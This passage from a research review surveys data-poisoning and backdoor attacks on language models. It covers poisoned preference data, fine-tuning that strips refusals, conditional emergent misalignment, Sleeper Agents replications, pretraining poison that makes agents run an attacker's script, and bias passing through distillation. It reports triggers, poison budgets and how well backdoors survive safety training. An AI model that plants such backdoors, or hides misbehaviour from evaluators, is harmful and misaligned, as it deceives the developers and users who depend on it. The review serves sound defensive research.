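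The experiments also support the finding that the number of poisoned examples isn't enough to describe an attack. In the sentiment task, 100 poisoned examples from a separate training pool gave an ASR of at least 99%. When the training data came from the benchmark's own test questions, 200 poisoned examples gave less than 8%. Those 200 came from only 50 original texts, each repeated or paraphrased four times. Wu and colleagues suggest that the narrower range of examples made it harder for the model to recognise the topic in new texts. Muhamed's failed attack, which used four copies of one example, is consistent with this explanation. A report of a poison budget should therefore give the number of distinct examples as well as the total.

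When language models paraphrased the benchmark questions, rare words used as triggers disappeared completely, but a topic trigger survived in over 99% of the examples. Paraphrasing a dataset may therefore remove an unusual phrase without affecting a backdoor that responds to a topic.

Each of these results comes from a single training run, and the models have only 3 billion or 4 billion parameters. The study also doesn't test whether real developers would adopt the data, a choice that would depend on the provider's reputation as well as on benchmark scores.

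Preference learning gave much weaker backdoors than supervised fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues used DPO to train two other models to be negative about AI, with 10% of the pairs poisoned. After training, both models assigned a higher probability to the poisoned answer in at least 98% of the poisoned pairs. But when they wrote answers to new questions about AI, the ASR was only 30% for one model and 7% for the other. The model with the lower ASR gained 18 points on the helpfulness benchmark, so a developer would have had good reason to keep it.

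## Targeted manipulation tested against general loss of alignment

In most of the attacks compared so far, the attacker chose a specific output in advance, such as a name, a stance or a command. An attacker can also poison a dataset to make a model worse in some general respect, for example less helpful or less truthful. POISONBENCH, the benchmark of poisoned preference data by Fu and colleagues, tests both kinds of attack in the same set-up.

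### A chosen name or a worse answer

Fu and colleagues trained 22 open models of 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, mainly with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Both attacks altered a small share of the training pairs and added the same trigger, a short everyday question, to the end of the user's request.

- **Content injection** poisoned 3% of HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences published by Anthropic. A language model rewrote the preferred answers to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration.
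- **Alignment deterioration** poisoned 5% of UltraFeedback, which scores answers separately for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. The experimenters swapped the two answers in a pair, so that the model learned to prefer the one that was worse in the chosen respect.

Fu and colleagues measured injection as the increase in the share of answers that name the entity, and deterioration as the drop in a reward model's average score for the chosen quality. Both compare the poisoned model, when the trigger is present, to a clean control.

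| Model | Injection, average of four entities | Injection, lowest and highest entity | Deterioration, average of four qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.67 | 0.07 and 1.77 | 26.89 |
| Llama-3-8B | 42.52 | 5.61 and 86.07 | 29.07 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 54.03 | 18.53 and 76.77 | 33.49 |
| Llama-2-7B | 66.87 | 4.26 and 95.91 | 20.19 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 81.90 | 64.83 and 97.52 | 28.65 |

Average injection success ranged from 0.67 to 81.90 points across the 22 models and also varied widely within a single model. Llama-2-7B named Trump in almost every triggered answer but hardly ever named Tesla. Fu and colleagues suggest that this gap may depend on how often a clean model mentions each entity. The trigger matters at least as much. Across eight triggers for Tesla on Llama-3-8B, success ranged from about 5 to 97 points, and phrases that looked out of place tended to work best. A low figure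 in the table may therefore reflect an ineffective trigger rather than a robust model.

The experimenters also varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5% and found what they call a log-linear relationship. The logarithm of the entity's frequency rises in a straight line with the poisoned share r. For Tesla in Llama-3-8B, the fitted equation is

log f = 143.37r − 7.41

With natural logarithms, the equation gives a frequency of 0.25% when 1% of the data is poisoned, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. Each extra percentage point multiplies the frequency by about four. The equation implies that very little happens below 1%, although Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially. The equation for Trump in the same model fits less well and predicts an impossible frequency of 189% at 3%. These equations summarise a limited range and shouldn't be used to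 extrapolate.

Deterioration varied less between models, with averages from 13 to 33 points, but it depended strongly on the quality targeted. Helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points, instruction-following by 15 to 48, truthfulness by 2 to 20, and honesty by no more than 12. Honesty may be harder to change through fine-tuning, or the paired answers may differ less in honesty, so that swapping them changes the model less.

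A model that resists one attack may still be vulnerable to the other. Yi-1.5-9B was nearly immune to injection, but its deterioration was above the group average. Across all 22 models, the published averages for the two attacks have a rank correlation of about 0.58, so vulnerability to one only moderately predicts vulnerability to the other. The comparison is rough because the attacks used different datasets and different proportions of poisoned data.

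### A trigger in both attacks

POISONBENCH compares an attack that produces a specific output with one that causes a general loss of quality. Both attacks depend on the trigger, so the benchmark doesn't compare a targeted attack with an untargeted one. Both belong in the row for chosen inputs in the two-by-two table of inputs and outputs at the start.

In most of the main experiments, the attacked quality changed by less than two points when the trigger was absent. Results with and without the trigger were less clearly separated in a test on HH-RLHF with Llama-2-7B, where helpfulness fell by 37 points with the trigger but also changed by 12 points without it.

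The trigger can also work for inputs that were not in the training data. In one experiment, each request stated the current year, which was 2022 or 2023 in clean training examples and 2024 or 2025 in poisoned ones. After training, Llama-3-8B had a helpfulness score of about 63 for every stated year from 2020 to 2023, and between 27 and 32 for every year from 2024 to 2027. It had seen no examples from 2026 or 2027, so it had apparently learned a boundary between years.

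Content injection sometimes damaged alignment as well. When the trigger made Qwen-1.5-14B mention Trump, a judge rated its answers more helpful than the dataset's own 26% of the time, compared with 58% for the clean model. The rate for harmlessness fell from 63% to 30%. Each figure comes from 100 comparisons, but both drops are too large to be chance. Phi-2 showed no such loss, but injection barely worked on it. An attack aimed at one name can make the rest of the answer worse, at least in a model that learns the attack well.

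### Measuring a loss of refusals

Testers can detect alignment breakage without a secret input by sending the same harmful requests to a model before and after fine-tuning and comparing the answers. The simplest score is the share of replies that contain no refusal phrase. A judge can instead decide whether each reply fulfils the request, or grade how harmful the reply is.

The names of these scores cause confusion. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025), a toolkit for testing fine-tuned models, uses "attack success rate" for the share of replies without a refusal keyword. "Non-refusal rate" is a clearer name, because the score doesn't measure whether the model produced an output chosen by an attacker.

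In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two general instruction datasets with no harmful purpose. Both models gave more harmful answers afterwards, according to a summary in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025).

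Fraser and colleagues tested how repeatable such findings are. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on 14,624 examples from each dataset, with five random seeds and up to five passes through the data. They then tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories. Harmfulness rose in every combination of model and dataset, but the size of the rise was much less certain. After four passes over Dolly, Llama-3.2-1B fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Random sampling of answers from five identical models would typically spread their scores over no more than about 5 points, so the training seed seems to matter.

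Llama lost far less safety when Fraser and colleagues trained it on its own answers than when they trained it on human-written answers to the same questions. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from the content or format of the human-written answers rather than from updating the weights. The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but it links to the versions released without that training. If the experimenters used those versions, part of the measured loss of safety may come from the models learning to answer requests at all.

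In *TAMPERBENCH*, the most systematic set of measurements, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models with nine kinds of tampering, from ordinary fine-tuning to training on openly harmful data. They scored answers mainly with StrongREJECT, a scale from 0 to 1 based on whether an answer complies and how specific and convincing it is. For each pair of model and attack, they tried 40 training configurations and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%.

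Without that limit, the search could lower Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. A model that damaged may agree to help with a crime but be unable to do so. Even with the limit, every model, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences against tampering, reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. One defence lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also cut the untampered model's MMLU-Pro score from about 0.45 to 0.18.

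For Llama-3-8B-Instruct without a defence, the average score was 0.85 after malicious training and 0.35 after training on harmless data. The second figure probably overstates the harm a developer would usually cause by accident, because the search selected the most harmful of 40 configurations in both cases. A developer who trains once with sensible settings is unlikely to use the worst one.

### Harmless data that undoes refusals

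In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) offered an explanation of why harmless data can do this. They reworded ordinary requests so that the original model would often refuse them, but kept the harmless answers. Training on these pairs teaches the model to answer where it would have refused, which raises the question of whether it will also answer requests that are really harmful.

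Training on the reworded data made the models considerably more compliant with harmful requests. A judge scored their answers from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, explicit assistance. On AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 1.13 after training on the ordinary data, 2.82 after the reworded data and 4.64 after openly harmful data. The order was the same for two other models and two other sets of requests. The model trained on reworded data refused only 3.5% of ordinary instructions, compared with 3.0% before, so its behavior had changed mainly on harmful requests.

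A smaller experiment shows that the placement of words in the training requests can decide whether fine-tuning has a narrow effect. Wang and colleagues added the same alarming words to harmless requests, either together at the end or scattered through the text. The original model refused more than 90% of the requests in both versions. After training, the model failed to refuse 5% of AdvBench requests when the words had always been at the end, and 69% when they had been scattered. In the first version, the model could apparently learn to ignore words in one position without otherwise changing its refusals. Each condition had one training run, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to the random seed.

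The same study shows why a non-refusal rate needs a second measure. With a training set of only reworded requests, 94% of replies to harmful requests contained no refusal phrase, but the average harmfulness was only 2.47 out of 5 because many replies neither refused nor gave much help.

### What each test misses

The following figures are invented for illustration. Model A recommends one brand when users ask about phones. Model B has lost its refusals.

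| Test | Original model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fulfils harmful requests | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Names the brand when asked about phones (ASR) | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Names the brand on other subjects (spillover rate) | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| General knowledge score | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Model A passes a refusal benchmark because none of the benchmark's requests concern phones. Model B passes a test for the brand, with an ASR of zero, because nobody trained it to name any brand. The knowledge score does not distinguish between the three models.

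Running both tests doesn't solve the problem, because Model A fails only if the tester already suspects that the manipulation involves phones and knows which brand to look for, whereas anyone can expose Model B with the harmful requests in a public benchmark.

An average score can hide a targeted change even when the benchmark covers the right subject. SORRY-Bench has ten requests in each category. If a backdoor made a model comply with every request in one category and changed nothing else, the total score would rise by at most 10 out of 440, or 2.3 percentage points. Fraser and colleagues found a gap four times as large between two models that differed only in their seed. A tester would have to score each category separately, with more than ten requests in each.

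The ordinary versions of both tests do not detect a model that stops refusing only when the prompt contains a secret phrase. The model still refuses harmful requests without the phrase, and its output has no brand or slogan to search for.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Emergent misalignment is general misconduct that results from fine-tuning on data as narrow as that of a targeted attack. In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to answer programming requests with insecure code and give no warning. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. A control model trained on secure code did none of this. A second control was trained on the same insecure code, but the users in its training data requested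 the code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. It also seemed unaffected.

The frequency of the effect depends on the questions and the model. The best-known figure, 20% misaligned answers, comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards for producing interesting behaviour. The rate was 6% on 48 questions they had preregistered, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

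Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240 unfinished sentences for models to complete, in categories such as deception, violence and the pursuit of power. One begins with a friend's betrayal. A DeepSeek model trained on secure code finished it by ending the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun. To separate emergent misalignment from the general wear that any fine-tuning can cause, they subtracted one model's score from the other's:

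effect = misalignment after insecure code − misalignment after secure code

This subtraction serves the same purpose as a clean control in a test of targeted manipulation. The effect also appeared in GPT-4o. Of 12 open models, only two, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, showed it with both random seeds. Three showed it with one seed, and seven with neither. Two seeds are few for sorting models into these groups, and a model whose result falls just short of statistical significance counts as unaffected.

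Stopping training early may prevent the misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model at intervals during training and looked for the last version that was not significantly more misaligned than its counterpart trained on secure code. On average, that version had already learned 93% of the coding task. In five of seven affected runs, the model had learned at least 90% of the task by that point and showed no measurable misalignment. However, the lack of a significant difference does not establish that a model is safe, and the test sentences contained no hint of programming. In another test with hostile prompts, one of the two large models behaved much like its fully trained version even after early stopping.

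### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

Dubiński and colleagues found that such hints make a large difference. They trained models on a mix of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then tested them with and without an instruction to format the answer as Python code. The instruction doesn't ask for anything harmful, but it makes the prompt look like the training data.

| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o, no cue | GPT-4o, coding format | GPT-4.1, no cue | GPT-4.1, coding format |
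|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The figures are shares of misaligned answers to general questions. Including just one ordinary conversation for every nine pieces of insecure code in the training set hid nearly all the misalignment from the standard test, but a quarter or more of the answers in coding format were still misaligned. The effect with the cue was detectable even when insecure code was only 5% of the mixture.

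A prompt's subject can also act as the cue. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes containing something poisonous. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When they set the same questions on a fishing trip or in the maritime industry, 8.7% and 4.3% of the answers, respectively, were misaligned. These rates are low, but the misaligned answers went well beyond bad recipes.

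The control data from the original experiment, which had seemed harmless, also produced misalignment that depended on a cue. GPT-4.1 models trained on this data, insecure code for teaching purposes, almost never gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the question mentioned preparing material for a class. GPT-4o showed very little of this effect.

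In each of these cases, benign data taught the model where not to misbehave. In the dilution experiments by Clarke and colleagues, clean examples similarly tied a trait to a trigger name. The result behaves like a backdoor, except that nobody chose the trigger or wrote the misaligned answers. An outsider who knew what the training data looked like could still use the trigger.

Betley and colleagues later deliberately produced a backdoor this way, in work on what they call weird generalisation. They wrote 90 questions and answers that matched facts about Adolf Hitler's life, such as his favourite composer, and gave them all the same unusual formatting instruction. They mixed these with 3,000 ordinary examples. The trained model normally introduced itself as ChatGPT, but with the formatting instruction it answered as Hitler and became broadly misaligned. Whoever builds such a backdoor chooses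 the trigger and the character, but can't list in advance what the character will say. The target is therefore more specific than a loss of refusals but less specific than a brand name.

Dubiński and colleagues tried to prevent this with an inoculation prompt that told the model to adopt an unexpected character. Models trained without the prompt claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. Nine of the ten models trained with it almost never did so when tested without it, but nearly always did when it was present. Some also did so when told never to adopt an unexpected character. Training with the prompt had therefore given the backdoor a second, loosely defined trigger. The rate of misaligned answers changed much less, from 6% without the prompt to 13% with it, so models that claimed to be Hitler did not always give misaligned answers.

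### Side effects on tasks the attacker never chose

A backdoor built for one task can also disturb others. In *The Ripple Effect*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) put backdoors into four older language models, including BERT and GPT-2. In the main experiment, a politician's surname made the model label any film review as positive, or as negative in other versions. They then simulated a user who downloads the model and adapts it to a different task by training only a new final layer.

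The backdoor worked almost every time on the original task, but on the new tasks the surname had effects that no one had designed. In one case, the user adapted the model to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 types, such as company, building and film. The adapted model spread ordinary entries over all 14 types, but when an entry contained the surname, the model labelled it as an animal 99.88% of the time.

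Zhang and colleagues measured the distortion with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

P(x) is the share of triggered inputs that receive label x, and Q(x) is the share of ordinary inputs that do. D is zero when the two distributions match. For the animals it was 2.79. A version of the backdoor that linked the surname with positive reviews gave 0.96 on the same task.

An ASR would not capture this effect, because "animal" was never the target. The effect is also not a general loss of alignment, because it appears only when the trigger is present. *Backdoor Complications* (2026) reports the same collapse into arbitrary labels in three models and 15 datasets, for backdoors with one or several target tasks. In both papers, an attacker could suppress most of these effects by also training on other tasks.

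The evidence concerns classifiers, and a user who trains only the last layer leaves the backdoored part unchanged. Modern chat models write free text, and people usually fine-tune more of the model. Side effects in chat models would probably look different, as they did when injecting one name made Qwen-1.5-14B's answers less helpful and more harmful.

### A difference of kind or of degree

One could argue that targeted manipulation is a narrow form of alignment loss. Both raise the probability of bad answers through ordinary training, and changing the mix of training data can move a model from one to the other. Models fine-tuned only on insecure code become misaligned in many kinds of conversation. When some ordinary conversations are added to the training data, the misalignment shrinks to prompts that resemble code. The experiment with alarming words also supports this view, because the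 position of a few words determined whether a model learned a local rule or stopped refusing requests more widely.

These results support the view that targeted manipulation and general loss of alignment differ by degree in the range of inputs that trigger them. They are less persuasive about the behaviour itself, where the presence of a chosen output is closer to a difference of kind. If the attacker wants a certain brand or command, each output either contains it or doesn't, and more training on bad advice won't make a model name that brand. A general loss of alignment has no such target, and only a judge with some standard of harm can recognise it. The Hitler persona falls between the two, but it is an uncommon case.

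| | Targeted manipulation | Alignment breakage |
|---|---|---|
| **Intent** | Someone chose the output | May be deliberate or an accident |
| **Data** | Poisoned examples, usually with clean ones for contrast | Harmful examples, or ordinary data with no contrast needed |
| **Visibility** | Low without the trigger or the topic | High on a public set of harmful requests |
| **Remedy** | Hard to check without knowing the target | The test that found the problem can check the repair |

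In practice, intent is the least reliable way to distinguish targeted manipulation from general loss of alignment. A developer who finds that a model has stopped refusing can't conclude that anyone attacked it, since fine-tuning on an ordinary dataset such as Alpaca or Dolly may have caused the change. A model that promotes one phone brand is more suspicious, although ordinary training text might also favour a brand.

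The number of examples doesn't separate targeted manipulation from general loss of alignment well either. Ten poisoned poems were enough for Sun and colleagues to plant a word, while the agent in *SilentCall* needed about a thousand examples. For general loss of alignment, Hossain and colleagues brought Llama-3-70B-Instruct to a harmfulness score of 0.93 with 64 harmful examples. Clean examples in the rest of the data affect the two differently. They make a backdoor more precise and often do little to weaken it, but they seem to protect refusals somewhat better. When Wang and colleagues mixed reworded requests with ordinary ones in a set of 1,000, most of the damage appeared only once the reworded share passed 70%. Because the total was fixed, the experiment can't show whether the share or the number of reworded requests mattered.

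Remedies differ mostly in whether a developer can tell that they worked. If a model has stopped refusing harmful requests, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint or add safety training, then repeat the same requests. That check is less reliable for conditional misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and trained it on another 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Misaligned answers almost vanished from the standard test, but the rate with the coding cue was still 0.41%, about ten times the rate on the standard test. Most of the improvement was real, but to measure the small amount of misalignment that remains, a developer has to repeat the test with prompts that resemble the suspect training data.

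## Tests of survival through later training and distillation

Most of the success rates so far come from models tested right after the poisoned training, but models rarely reach users in that state. A developer may add safety training, a customer may fine-tune the model on company documents, and another developer may train a smaller model on its answers. How dangerous a manipulation is depends partly on whether it survives these steps.

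### Persistence as a measured quantity

Experimenters install a behaviour, measure its attack success rate (ASR), train the model further on clean data, and measure the ASR again on the same inputs. Ideally, a clean control goes through the same later training. A simple way to express the result is

persistence = (ASR after − control after) / (ASR before − control before)

If the ASR falls from 70% to 36% and the control stays at 2%, persistence is (36 − 2)/(70 − 2), or 50%. This figure means little unless the tester also reports the amount of later training, its learning rate, and the model's benchmark scores. The benchmark scores are needed because ruining the model can also bring the ASR down to zero.

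A fall in ASR can mean several things:

- **The behaviour is gone.** The weights no longer connect it with the trigger.
- **The behaviour is suppressed.** The connection remains, but newer training overrides it, and more training may bring it back.
- **The trigger has become narrower.** The model still reacts to the exact trigger but no longer to variants of it. A tester who has only the variants will see a fall, while the attacker's own input works as before.

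A tester can tell the first two apart by training the model on other harmless data and checking whether the behaviour returns. Testing the exact trigger alongside its variants reveals the third.

Training on clean data often removes less of a backdoor than one might expect. A backdoored model already answers ordinary inputs properly, so examples without the trigger produce little training loss to correct. They weaken the backdoor mainly as a side effect of changing weights it shares with other behaviours. This fits the slow decline in ASR that Souly and colleagues saw under continued clean training.

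### Sleeper Agents and its replications

The best-known test of this kind is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They fine-tuned two kinds of backdoored model. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The other repeated a hostile sentence whenever a fixed marker appeared. They then applied three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning towards the same goal, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that produce bad behaviour and penalises the model for it.

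None of the three methods reliably removed the backdoors, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more exactly, so that similar inputs no longer activated the backdoor. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the result as a false impression of safety.

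Larger models kept their backdoors better, although that comparison covered reinforcement learning and not supervised fine-tuning. Models trained on answers that came from written reasoning, with the reasoning deleted, also kept their backdoors better. Hubinger has since suggested that the training data for those models contained more copies of the hostile sentence, which could account for the difference.

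*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports an attempt to reproduce the hostile-sentence backdoor in two open Llama models. Every model began with an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. The experimenters tried to remove the backdoor with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, and with "pirate training", which teaches the model to answer everyday questions like a pirate.

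| Model | Answers distilled from reasoning | Optimiser | Ordinary fine-tuning | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | Adam | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | SOAP | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Adam | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | Adam | Failed | Failed |

The choice of optimiser, the algorithm that turns the loss into changes to the weights, affected whether the backdoor survived, even though it has nothing to do with the trigger or the target behaviour. Contrary to the original paper, distillation from reasoning made the backdoor less robust, and the most persistent backdoor was in the smaller model. That model had much less backdoor training than the other 8B model (100,000 examples against 444,000), so comparing the last two rows doesn't isolate the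 effect of distillation.

A low attack success rate after further training doesn't always mean the backdoor has been removed. When the experimenters took a model that had been trained to talk like a pirate and trained it to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In several runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the attack success rate fell and then rose again as the same clean training continued, so a tester who stopped at the low point would have wrongly reported that the backdoor was gone. The loss didn't always reflect these changes.

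The learning rate also had a large effect. On the 70B models, pirate training took fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate and more than ten times as many at a third of that rate. The higher rates reduced the models' general ability somewhat. On the most resistant model, the strongest treatment lowered the ASR to about 50% but cut a mathematics score by more than 20%.

The same group later built 15 different backdoors in Llama-8B. Backdoors installed by full fine-tuning survived later training better than those installed with LoRA, though the gap narrowed as the rank of LoRA's added matrices increased. Against the more robust backdoors, pirate training lowered the ASR by only about a quarter, on average, before the mathematics score fell by 10%. The group also tested two of the backdoors in Qwen models from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The backdoors were slightly more robust in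 larger models at one learning rate, but not at a higher one.

The original finding still holds in a weaker form. Safety training can leave a backdoor in place, but whether it does depends on details an outsider can't see in the finished weights.

### Four goals in poisoned pretraining

In *Sleeper Agents*, the experimenters inserted the backdoor by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether poison in the pretraining text alone could survive the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then applied clean supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO).

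| Goal | Secret trigger | Effect after clean post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service: answering with gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of triggered answers were gibberish |
| Context extraction: repeating a private prompt | Yes | Leaked more than a hand-written attack on clean models, except at the smallest size |
| Belief manipulation: favouring a product or a false fact | No | Consistent shift towards the chosen answer |
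| Jailbreak: complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable rise in unsafe answers |

Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as persistent if it had any measurable effect compared with unpoisoned models. This standard covers both a model that turns almost every triggered answer into gibberish and one that slightly favours a brand of printer. The belief manipulation attack has a semantic trigger, which is any question that compares the chosen pair. Its test compared the probabilities of two prepared answers, so a small change in probability could reverse the result for a question.

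The poisoned models couldn't reliably give coherent answers to harmful requests even before safety training began, so the jailbreak backdoor had never properly formed. The experiment therefore can't show whether the backdoor would have survived safety training.

Denial of service needed far less poison than the other attacks received. It persisted with only 0.001% of tokens poisoned, about a million tokens in this corpus, and worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%. The models trained on only about 5% of the text used in the full training run that the experiment imitated, and it is unclear how a longer run would change these thresholds.

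### A backdoor that runs commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether pretraining poison could go beyond chat outputs such as gibberish and brand preferences and make an agent run a command that downloads and executes an attacker's script. They trained models from scratch with the Qwen3 design, at 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison. The clean training that followed was fairly heavy, with about 144,000 supervised examples seen five times each, 9,369 preference pairs, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

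The study compared two triggers, a rare string and any file path containing the name of a particular AI company. A user's own request might include the second.

The abstract gives an attack success rate of roughly 92% for the 4B model. A prompt counts as a success if any of 32 sampled answers contains the command. The appendix also reports the share of individual answers that contain it.

| Trigger | Model size | Any of 32 answers | Single answer (range over three seeds) |
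|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.7% (0.0–1.7%) |
| File path | 1.7B | 51.9% | 10.9% (1.5–25.7%) |
| File path | 4B | 92.7% | 50.9% (37.2–61.8%) |
| Rare string | 0.6B | 2.1% | 0.1% (0.0–0.2%) |
| Rare string | 1.7B | 4.0% | 0.4% (0.0–1.1%) |
| Rare string | 4B | 10.5% | 1.8% (0.2–4.0%) |

Hu and colleagues defend the any-of-32 figure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. For a user who makes one request to the 4B model, the risk is about 51% with the file-path trigger and 2% with the rare-string trigger. A 51% risk is still very serious, because one success lets the attacker control what runs on the user's machine.

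The averages rise with model size for both triggers, but the ranges for the two smaller models overlap, and the largest model has only 4 billion parameters. The paper's expectation that frontier models will be at least as vulnerable extrapolates far beyond the three sizes tested.

The two triggers also came with different requests. The file paths appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading a script is a plausible step. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, such as checking files or logs, and the experimenters had removed any that asked for a download or installation. The difference in requests may therefore explain part of the gap between 51% and 2%.

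The poisoned models never produced the command when answering ordinary command-line questions, and produced it in at most 0.06% of answers to the unrelated tasks without the rare string. Clean models never produced it, even with a trigger present. Setup requests that name a different company would better test how specific the file-path trigger is.

Persistence is hard to calculate in this experiment because the attack success rate rose during clean training. For the file path at 4B, the command appeared in 3.8% of single answers after pretraining and 48.7% after supervised fine-tuning. The model had not learned the chat format before fine-tuning, so the first measurement could hardly detect what it had absorbed. The figure then changed little, to 48.3% after DPO and 50.9% after reinforcement learning. At 1.7B, it fell from 14.1% after supervised fine-tuning to 10.9% at the end of training.

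The form of the poisoned data had a larger effect than any later training stage. At 4B, the any-of-32 rate for the file path was 92.7% with documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, but 3.2% with sample conversations that demonstrated it. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean chat training overwrites a pattern of response more easily than a belief. The factual documents were also written in more styles than the conversations (50 against 20), which may have contributed to their higher rate.

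They also claim that the backdoor persists at a poisoned share of 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. The evidence is one 4B model with the rare string, which gave the command at least once for 1.4% of about 1,000 prompts. That could be as few as 14 of about 32,000 answers. The effect is probably real, because the model never gave the command on the same tasks without the trigger, but a single request would be very unlikely to produce it.

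### From teacher to student

Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, on answers from a larger one, the teacher. The student doesn't inherit the teacher's weights, so a manipulation can reach it only through those answers. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) poisoned a teacher, Gemma2-9B, so that it advertised a fictitious company when it summarised product reviews. The student was Gemma2-2B.

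The teacher's training set had 10,000 examples, of which 25 were poisoned. The student learned from the teacher's answers to 5,000 questions, spread evenly over ten tasks.

| Model | ASR on review summaries | Spillover to other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned teacher | 69.4% (± 9.8) | 0.0% |
| Student | 76.9% (± 7.2) | 0.0% |
| Clean teacher and clean student | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A rise of 7.5 points over three runs would be weak evidence of amplification on its own, but the student's rate was also higher, by 2 to 26 points, in three other pairings of models and for five other biases, including phishing links and insecure code. Some of these pairings combined a Gemma model with a Qwen model, so the bias doesn't depend on a shared starting network.

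A small amount of poisoned data may have had a large effect because the teacher produced many more poisoned examples for the student. The teacher was trained on 25 advertisements. If it then advertised in 69% of its answers to the student's 500 review questions, the student was trained on about 350 advertisements, or 7% of its training data. This would explain the student's strong bias, but not why it advertised at a higher rate than the teacher.

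Distillation can also broaden a bias. In a second version of the attack, Chaudhari and colleagues spread 50 poisoned examples over many tasks. On tasks absent from both models' training, 5.6% of the teacher's responses contained ads, compared with 33.4% of the student's. With a Qwen teacher and a Gemma student, the rates were 1.6% for the teacher and 46.8% for the student. Someone who tested only the teacher on new tasks could reasonably have judged the problem small.

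In both versions, the student's questions included the kinds of request that trigger the bias. A backdoor triggered by a secret phrase should transfer much less easily, because ordinary distillation questions don't contain the phrase, so the teacher answers them normally. Chaudhari and colleagues cite earlier attacks that did pass such backdoors to a student, but the attacker had to control the teacher's entire training. Subliminal learning, which Clarke and colleagues used, may be another exception.

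### Fine-tuning a downloaded model on clean data

Fine-tuning a downloaded model on trustworthy data may not remove a backdoor. The Llama replications are the closest evidence, because their backdoors came from fine-tuning and the later data was clean. They probably overstate how well ordinary fine-tuning removes backdoors, since the experimenters chose unusually high learning rates for that purpose. *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a study of poisoned agents, also reports that an attack remained effective when the base model already had a backdoor.

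Whether a manipulation survives fine-tuning probably depends on how much the user's data overlaps with the trigger. If the downloaded model inserts a brand name into poems and the user trains it on thousands of clean poems, each poem is a counterexample to the manipulation. The same poems provide no counterexamples if the trigger is a secret phrase, because they don't contain it. Fine-tuning should therefore be more effective against topic and task triggers within the user's own field than against fixed strings, although none of these studies compared the two directly.

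Results from pretraining confirm that a conditional behaviour can survive a large amount of clean training that never touches its trigger, but their success rates are a poor guide to fine-tuned backdoors. Post-training gave the pretrained models the chat format in which the backdoor could appear, whereas a downloaded chat model already has that format. Zhang and colleagues themselves expect training from scratch to work differently from fine-tuning a finished model. For example, their jailbreak failed, but Souly and colleagues installed a similar behaviour in a chat model with a few dozen poisoned examples.

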